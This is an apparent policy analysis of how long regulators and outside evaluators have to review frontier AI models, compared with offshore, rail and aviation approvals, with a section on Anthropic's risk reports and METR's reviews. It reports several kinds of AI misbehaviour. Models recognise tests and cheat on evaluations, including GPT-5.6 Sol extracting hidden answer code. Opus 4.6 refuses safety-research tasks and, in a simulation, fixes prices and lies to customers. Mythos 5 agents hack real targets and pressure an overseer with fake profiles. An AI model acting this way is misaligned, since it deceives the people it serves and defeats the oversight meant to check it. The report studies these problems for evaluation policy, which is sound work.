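The main time limit in aircraft certification applies to the manufacturer. An application to certify a large airliner is valid for five years, and an application for most smaller aircraft is valid for three. If the manufacturer needs longer, it can apply again or ask for an extension, but it may then have to meet requirements that came into force after its original application. This prevents a company from using old safety standards by applying many years before the aircraft is ready.

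Large airliners often take more than five years to certify. Boeing applied for certification of the 787 in 2003 and received it about eight years later, in 2011. Airbus applied to the FAA for the A350-900 in 2008 and received American certification about six years later, in 2014. The manufacturers were designing, building and flight-testing the aircraft for much of that time, so, as with the reactor assessments, the dates do not show how long the regulator's work took.

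### New designs and modified ones

Most frontier releases resemble a modified aircraft or offshore platform more than a new design, so it is more useful to compare them with how long other industries take to approve a change. The offshore and rail figures below are legal or planned limits, and the aircraft figures are actual durations.

| Regime | First approval | Approval of a change |
|---|---|---|
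| British offshore production installation | 180 days | 90 days |
| Australian offshore facility | 90 days | 30 days |
| EU rail vehicle | Four months | Four months; one month for further vehicles of an approved type |
| Large airliner | About six to eight years | About five to six years |

Offshore revisions are also much more common than first approvals. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026) list 752 revised safety cases and 138 new ones from 2016 to 2025, more than five revisions for each new case. A regulator with this mix of work needs revisions to be quick. If NOPSEMA gave each revision the 90 days it has for a new case, assessors would have up to three times as long for most of their cases, but companies would wait up to three times as long for an answer.

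British companies do not need acceptance for every modification. *Health & Safety*, a page from the offshore energy trade body OEUK, relays HSE's guidance that a change is probably material if it alters the grounds on which HSE accepted the safety case. This includes changes to the reasoning behind decisions about risk and changes that require reassessing whether the controls on major hazards are adequate. By this standard, a new model that scores slightly better in coding might not need a new acceptance, but one that has become better at recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, probably would.

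HSE saves time on a material change by assessing only the affected parts of the case. Under its instructions, specialists do not need to reassess information HSE has already accepted, and the 2015 regulations require the company to show clearly where it has made revisions. Burger found that during the move to the new rules, some companies failed to mark their changes, so inspectors had to read the whole document. Others rewrote the entire case, which then needed a complete reassessment.

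A frontier developer could easily mark the changes in its documents, but it would struggle to mark what has changed in the model. Engineers who replace a pump on a platform can usually tell which other systems it affects, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to touch. The developer would have to repeat many of the old tests to show which parts of the old safety case still hold, and that would use up some of the time a shorter review is supposed to save.

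HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that because small changes can add up, a company must re-examine its whole safety case within five years of first acceptance, and at least every five years after that. Getting a material change accepted does not restart the five years, because HSE looks only at the part that changed. The company carries out the review itself, preferably with some people who do not run the installation or maintain its safety case, and sends HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE can order a review at any time, for instance if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation. It can also order revisions to a case and, if they are inadequate, suspend the case, which forces the company to stop operating.

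Five years would be far too long between full reviews of a frontier model. At its average pace in 2026, OpenAI would release 32 top models in that time. A rule for AI could instead require a full review after a set number of upgrades, or whenever a developer retrains its base model.

Even HSE's shorter period for changes, 90 days, is longer than any gap between top releases at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, while Australia's 30 days would fit within nearly all of those gaps. HSE also does not let a company submit two safety cases for the same installation at once. If it treated each developer's series of top models as one installation, it could decide on about four cases a year per developer, while OpenAI was finishing more than six models a year.

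Aviation gives less reason to expect large time savings. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply to amend the existing certificate. In general, the changed parts and anything they affect must meet the latest requirements, while the rest can often stay under the older ones. Boeing still needed almost six years, from 2005 to 2011, to get its 747-8 freighter approved as an amendment to the 747's certificate, and the 737 MAX took about five. Both were very large modifications, with new engines and many other changes. Minor changes are far quicker, and regulators let approved manufacturers sign off many of them without a separate application. The time saved depends on how much of the old design the manufacturer keeps, and an AI developer that retrains its base model keeps very little.

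## How long outside testers had frontier models before release, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2024, outside organisations that test frontier models before release have mostly reported having between three working days and four weeks. HSE allows itself much longer, 90 days, for a modified oil platform, and its specialists start from an argument the company has already written. External evaluators start with a model, run their own tests on a few kinds of risk and send the results to the developer, which decides whether to release. Assessing a whole safety case would involve more work, so these periods are closer to a minimum for outside review.

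*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (Chen, 2026) lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Michael Chen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. Three of those documents confirm some of his entries: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and a notice about GPT-4.5 from METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR (2026) also published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not on Chen's list. The remaining figures come from Chen's list, which in most cases quotes the system card or the evaluator's report.

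A stated period can mean the days between receiving a model and its release, or the days the evaluator spent working on it. These can differ a lot, because an evaluator may receive the model over a weekend or have to report results a week before the launch. An evaluator with two weeks of access might therefore test for only six days. Evaluators also often test a checkpoint that the developer then trains further, so they may never see the version released to the public.

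| Model and release | Tester | Days from first access to release | Time spent testing | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruitment began about seven months before | Not stated | Not stated | Chen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" of access | A February 2024 checkpoint | Chen |
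| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 75 | Not stated | Various checkpoints | Chen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 | 12 days | Not stated | Chen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 | 6 days | Not stated | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | Not stated | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 | Not stated | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
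| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI; Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 | Three weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Less than a week | Early checkpoint | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | Chen |
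| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 | 8 days | Not stated | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | Not stated | One-week window | Not stated | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | Early checkpoint | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | Not stated | One-week window | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 | Not stated | Early checkpoint, then another two days later | Anthropic |
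| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | At least 21 | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Final checkpoint | METR |

CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI. Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks.

None of these entries gives the number of days a tester had with the final version. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its report does not state how long it had access. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, but the 15 days it reports were for METR's work on the early checkpoints.

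Some of the dates show how long the developer had to act on what the testers found. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended about four days before launch. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before release, the longest gap of the five. Less than a week is enough to adjust a filter or delay the launch, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. If testers find a serious problem that late, the developer must choose between missing its launch date and releasing the model with the problem unfixed.

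### The Financial Times report and o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, by comparison, had six months of testing. City AM's account of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

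The testers also complained that the work had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Testers fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further on custom data) to find out what a determined person could get from it. This also requires outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only for older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

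OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. A former technical employee had criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical.

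Automation saves time on tests that a computer can run and score. A developer can run thousands of questions overnight, while the experts who probed GPT-4 did much of their work by hand. But people still have to interpret the results. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, included reading failed attempts to find out whether the model or the test caused the failures.

The claim that checkpoints are nearly identical to the final model is harder to accept without evidence about that particular model. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on tests related to weapons and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so it used the highest score from any checkpoint in its capability assessment. An outside tester with one checkpoint cannot compare scores this way, though it can repeat a few key tests on the final version.

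The accounts of o3's testing conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI reports that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR, as Chen quotes it, wrote of "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the figures agree if OpenAI left out weekends. If OpenAI counted calendar days, METR may have included time for preparation or analysis. The Financial Times's "days" is probably right for some of o3's testers but not for METR, because the newspaper was describing a wider group that included OpenAI's own staff.

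The six-month figure for GPT-4 is less precise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but Chen found no statement of how long any of them had the model. Some may have used it for only a few afternoons. The total time OpenAI spent testing a model before release may well have fallen from months to weeks or days, but each tester's time may not have fallen by as much.

### Claude Opus 4.6

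Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 system card describes work by several outside testers, and two of them took very different positions on whether the model might be misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

AISI spent three working days testing whether an early checkpoint of the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It found no sabotage in its set of tasks. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, less often than its predecessors, including Opus 4.5, which refused in 60%.

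The same tests gave a reason to doubt the reassuring result. Opus 4.6 mentioned in 2.3% of interactions that it was being tested, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising tests. When shown two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. When shown a single test conversation, it recognised the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. AISI warned that the model might therefore behave differently in a real situation. It also warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it, and that AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios.

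AISI could do this much in three days because it already had the tasks and had run them on earlier Claude models. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. The three days covered only this subject. Anthropic reports that AISI and CAISI between them also assessed the model's weapons-related and cyber capabilities and its safeguards, so AISI may have had Opus 4.6 for longer than three days.

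Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another the following Monday. In preliminary testing it found no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little from its existing tests about how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. It expected that developing the new experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. It decided not to give a formal assessment and agreed a statement with Anthropic that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

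Monday's checkpoint arrived eight working days before the launch, and Chen reports that Apollo has indicated it had less time than that. Even eight days might not have been enough, because Apollo had to invent a test before it could run one. Anthropic did some of this research itself by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and checking how its behaviour changed, which an outsider who can only send the model prompts cannot do.

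Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, and Apollo had no power to make it wait. By contrast, a company has to wait when Australia's offshore regulator says it cannot decide yet.

Anthropic had a lot of other evidence by then. Its automated audit alone ran about 2,400 test conversations per model, and it also studied how its own staff and some outside customers used Opus 4.6. The company could reasonably argue that one missing assessment did not change the overall conclusion. In a safety case, it would have had to make that argument openly and explain what the remaining evidence showed about a model that could often recognise a test.

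The other outside results show that a short test can find a lot when the question is clear. In one week, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of cybersecurity challenges and had it assist specialists with real tasks. This work uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and proprietary software. Andon Labs was measuring how well the model could run a simulated vending machine business when it noticed that the model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds.

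Anthropic's own evaluators were short of time as well. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. It did not think Opus 4.6 had done so, but it warned that teams working to short deadlines may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Anthropic also skipped three of the 40 challenges in a public cybersecurity test, partly because of timing.

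### What evaluators could not do

METR had six days to test o1-preview. It found that the model did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. An inability argument needs that limit, because someone with better software or more patience might still produce dangerous behaviour that a tester failed to get out of the model in six days.

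METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model of November 2025. It gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of greatly accelerating AI research or surviving on its own outside human control, the two risks it had studied.

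The assessment still had gaps. METR wanted to compare the model's performance in OpenAI's own coding software with its performance in METR's, but could not run both on the same tasks during the assessment. It relied on OpenAI's assurances about the model's training without verifying them. It also did not assess whether the model might sabotage its developer. METR had considered this risk for GPT-5 but had come to think that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

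METR saved some effort by building on its evaluation of GPT-5 three months earlier. It had concluded then that small further improvements were unlikely to be dangerous, so it now had to check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement. HSE assesses a material change to a platform in a similar way. To extend the new result to later models, METR also projected the trend forward. It estimated that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too short for either danger. If a projection like this holds, one evaluation can cover several releases. METR warned that a breakthrough in methods or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend.

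By June 2026, METR could no longer measure time horizons well enough to check such a projection. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
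|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI shared.

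Another month with the same tasks would not have helped METR much, because it needed tasks that the model could not cheat on, including some long enough to measure a more capable model. Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of nearly all its cybersecurity tests. The model scored 0.61 on one set of AI research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative judgement and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

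Testing a finished model cannot answer some questions, however long the tester has. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour fairly easy to see, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It thinks an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. After the o3 evaluation, METR had also suggested testing models during development, because tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances.

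Developers also set the terms on which evaluators work. METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR advised the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

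### Whether the time has shrunk

The disclosed periods get shorter if the comparison starts with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. OpenAI's outside experts began testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch, and no later entry in the table comes close to that. But these experts worked with various checkpoints over the whole period, and some continued until late June, more than a month after the release. METR and AISI were usually running a prepared set of tests, which takes less time.

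Comparing the same tester and developer over time is fairer. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week at most with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and two to three weeks with o3 that April. It had three weeks with GPT-5 in August and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR's time with OpenAI's models was rising when the Financial Times published its report. The drop in November was small, and METR was then assessing a modest upgrade to a model it already knew.

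AISI's record with Anthropic suggests the opposite. AISI had at most five working days with Sonnet 4.5 before launch day. It had Opus 4.5 for eight days, including a weekend, which leaves six working days if testing was continuous. It had three working days with Opus 4.6. The time halved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but there are only three cases, and AISI may have been answering a narrower question each time.

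These comparisons show only that outside testers had much longer with OpenAI's models in 2023 and early 2024 than they have usually had since, and that the time has not steadily declined since September 2024. It has stayed short while the models have become harder to test. In September 2024, METR's main difficulty was that its tests might understate what a model could do. By 2026, evaluators also had to deal with models that recognised tests or cheated on them.

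The undisclosed periods could change this conclusion. Chen's list includes only models with a stated or approximate testing period, and many others had outside testing of unknown length. Google DeepMind has one entry, from February 2024. Developers may be more willing to publish a period when it is generous, which would make the disclosed periods longer on average than the undisclosed ones. But evaluators often mention a short period to caution readers about their results, which would have the opposite effect. METR, for example, wrote that it had done most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

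The longest recent testing period only just reaches the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, which left exactly 20 weekdays before the release, counting that day. METR sent its preliminary results on the 17th of those weekdays.

Developers could settle most of these questions by publishing four dates for each tester: when it received its first checkpoint, when it received the final version, when it finished testing, and when the company decided to release the model. They would also need to say what the tester was asked to examine, because three days may be enough time to repeat an old test but far too little to design a new one.

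### Reports published after release

Developers publish some safety evidence only after releasing the model. Anthropic had promised a separate report on sabotage risk for models more capable than Opus 4.5. It had prepared one for Opus 4.6 by the launch but published it five days later, on 10 February. On 24 April 2026, a year after releasing o3, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card with tests of how well a monitor could detect unsafe behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Because the Opus 4.6 report was ready by the launch, it could have informed Anthropic's decision to release the model. Tests added a year after release can inform only decisions about whether to keep the model available, or about its successors.

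Outside evaluators' reports can be late too. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives the dates of its evaluation reports. Those on o1-preview and GPT-5 came out on release day, but the GPT-4o report appeared on 7 August 2024, 86 days after launch, and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet report took more than a month. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the public release, so prospective users could read it first.

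METR has also begun work that does not depend on release dates. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced periodic assessments of each AI company as a whole, covering the risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. These draw on model tests, information from the companies and evidence of how people use the systems. METR lists one round from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. A company can release several models during a round that long, so the assessors have to judge how it develops and monitors its models in general. This approach gives them more time, but someone still has to check whether the assessment applies to each new model.

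## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

METR has also reviewed safety arguments that a developer wrote itself. Since October 2025 Anthropic has published several long reports on the risks from its models, and METR has examined the reasoning and private evidence behind two of them and one section of a third. These reviewed reports are among the closest published examples of a full safety argument for a frontier model with outside review. The reviews took four to ten weeks, and each came out at least five weeks after the model's release.

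Anthropic does not call these documents safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the term might imply that the company had met a preset level of risk, whereas they were describing the level they thought existed. The reports still resemble safety cases in that each has a top claim, supporting claims with evidence, and a statement of which models it covers.

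### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. By 20 August, 90 days later, it had a draft report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice, since it had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require one. Bowman and colleagues say they prioritized a complete and clear assessment over speed.

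Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then described nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning a later model's training data, and explained why each was unlikely.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision about the threshold. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify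 Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training between models.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an important point in the report. Opus 4 can reason in writing before it answers, and Anthropic relies partly on reading that reasoning to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only a few days might have had to accept the first answer.

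An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing. It also thought Anthropic had been too confident that the model's ability to recognise tests had not distorted the results. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was low.

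Anthropic (2025) finalised the report on 26 October and published it with METR's review two days later, 159 days after releasing Opus 4. By then Anthropic had also released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 followed within four weeks. The report remained useful for Opus 4.1 because Anthropic had specified which similar models the conclusions covered. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 qualified, based partly on private information about how it differed from Opus 4.

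### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic (2026) says in its policy updates that it had promised this report because it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold at which its policy would require one, and because the assessments involved were more subjective than the company would like. METR began its official review on 11 February 2026, the day after Anthropic published the report.

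METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took 29 days from start to publication, and the initial assessment took up less than half of that time. METR spent 14 days examining the report, asking about more than two dozen points and sending Anthropic a draft review. Anthropic took six days to revise the report, and METR sent back an updated review the following day. METR published both versions of its review eight days later, on 12 March, after Anthropic had checked them for confidential information.

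A review of this length would fit within the ten to twelve weeks between the releases of Anthropic's latest top models. But for the review to inform the launch decision, Anthropic would have to hand over the report about a month before the release, when the final model might not be ready. METR had also already reviewed the pilot report, which had a similar structure, so a reviewer new to this kind of argument would probably need longer.

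METR mainly objected that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed misbehaviour, especially if Opus 4.6 could recognise when it was being tested. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR itself found 19 attempts at cheating, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

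METR also questioned the staff survey from which Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. Five of the 16 employees had originally said the model already could, or probably could within three months. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have pressured them.

Anthropic shared some of the relevant evidence with METR only in correspondence. It had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic check by staff had found these no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor. The revised report resolved another two significant and six minor issues.

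METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence could not have existed before the release, so the same review done then would have reached a weaker conclusion unless Anthropic had supplied other evidence.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto it, and METR made only one change after Anthropic's check, rewording its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained.

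### The company-wide Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3 loosened the company's commitment to pause development and introduced periodic Risk Reports covering all its models together. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), is dated February and is more than 100 pages long, with about 45 pages on sabotage and about 24 on chemical and biological weapons.

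METR reviewed only the five-page section on automated research. It started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, finished on 27 April, and published the review on 8 May (METR, 2026). Besides the five pages, METR had to study a supplementary document and information from its previous review. Until 16 March it was also assessing four AI companies at the same time. The 63 days from start to publication are therefore a poor measure of how much work the review took.

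METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on the same staff survey. The survey's most sceptical answer option was that the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, which could mean 1% or 49%. METR also learned that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

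METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also used its own tests and the fact that nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

| Document reviewed | Main model and its release | METR's official review began | Review published | Length of review | Time since the model's release |
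|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days | 159 days |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days | 35 days |
| February Risk Report, section on automated research | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 days | 92 days |

The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

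Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, could have requested an outside review of this report but did not. He thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

### When a report or a review is due

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model in public use on that date and any internal model Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

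Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release but does not have to publish a new Risk Report. It must publish an extra risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models.

Anthropic decides which differences are significant. A system card can count as an earlier public analysis, so the baseline rises as the company releases more capable models. A series of modest upgrades might therefore never trigger an extra analysis, even if the last model is much more capable than anything in the latest Risk Report. The next Risk Report should cover the combined change within about six months. HSE's five-yearly reviews of offshore safety cases also exist because small changes can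 add up.

Anthropic must seek an outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that outsiders cannot meaningfully judge the risk. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases.

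The reviewer receives the report after the chief executive has approved it, and within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. It has not promised to hold back a model until the review is complete.

Only one of METR's three reviews came out within 30 days of starting, and it covered a single type of risk. Reviewing all 186 pages of the August report in that time would be much harder, though the policy allows Anthropic to divide the work among several reviewers. The policy also gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in 2026, since they can publish whatever they like as long as they protect confidential information.

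### Periodic reports or a report for each release

Requiring a safety report before each release has serious drawbacks. AI companies are often in a rush to launch, and launches are already complicated. If an unfinished report can block a launch, staff will face great pressure to finish it on time, even if the quality suffers. The company may also pull safety researchers away from more useful work to help write it. Anthropic's evaluators already worked under time pressure before the Opus 4.6 launch, and a longer list of requirements would have added to that pressure.

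Release is also a late point to assess some risks. Anthropic uses its frontier models internally first, and during that time a model could sabotage the company's research or a thief could steal it. A requirement tied to release also wouldn't apply to a model like Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. It might even encourage a company to keep its best models internal, where outsiders know less about them.

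A government could instead require a report every three months, or give developers a month after each release to publish one. Developers would then have time to do the work properly without delaying a release, and could avoid disclosing details of a model before its launch. METR's review of Opus 4.6 would have missed a one-month deadline by only a few days.

A periodic deadline can still lead to rushed work if it comes too often. Anthropic used to repeat certain evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and used the extra time to improve the tests. It then changed the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A six-month interval is easier for the developer to manage, but more can go wrong before the next report.

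The main objection to periodic reporting is that the report may come after the harm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, after the August report, and has until mid-February 2027 to publish the next one. The first Risk Report to cover Fable 5.1 could therefore appear about 24 weeks after the model's release. Users would have the system card in the meantime, but it would not contain the company-wide assessment that makes the Risk Reports useful.

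Supporters of periodic reports can answer that the previous report is good evidence about the next model, as long as AI improves gradually and the safeguards are stronger than they currently need to be. Ideally, the safeguards would be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months.

Frontier models probably no longer meet these conditions. METR examined private information about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier, and concluded that training had changed too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk also rose between its first two Risk Reports. If models can change this much in ten weeks, a six-month-old report is weak evidence that newer models are safe.

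Anthropic disclosed some problems late. In its August report, it said that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This disclosure came four months after the gap ended. In February, while the filters were still not running on these chats, the company had listed such filters among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. METR did not review that section.

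A report before every release would not necessarily have done better. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months, and the launch checks apparently did not reveal the gap. Those checks focused on the models, but the failure was in how the company applied its safeguards. A company-wide review is better suited to finding that kind of problem, as long as someone checks whether the safeguards are running.

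Other incidents became public between reports. A letter to Anthropic from a US congressional office (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) cites AISI's 4 August disclosure that agents running on Mythos 5 had tried to hack real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Waiting for the next Risk Report would have been a poor way to deal with this, particularly because Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as one of the reports' main risk categories.

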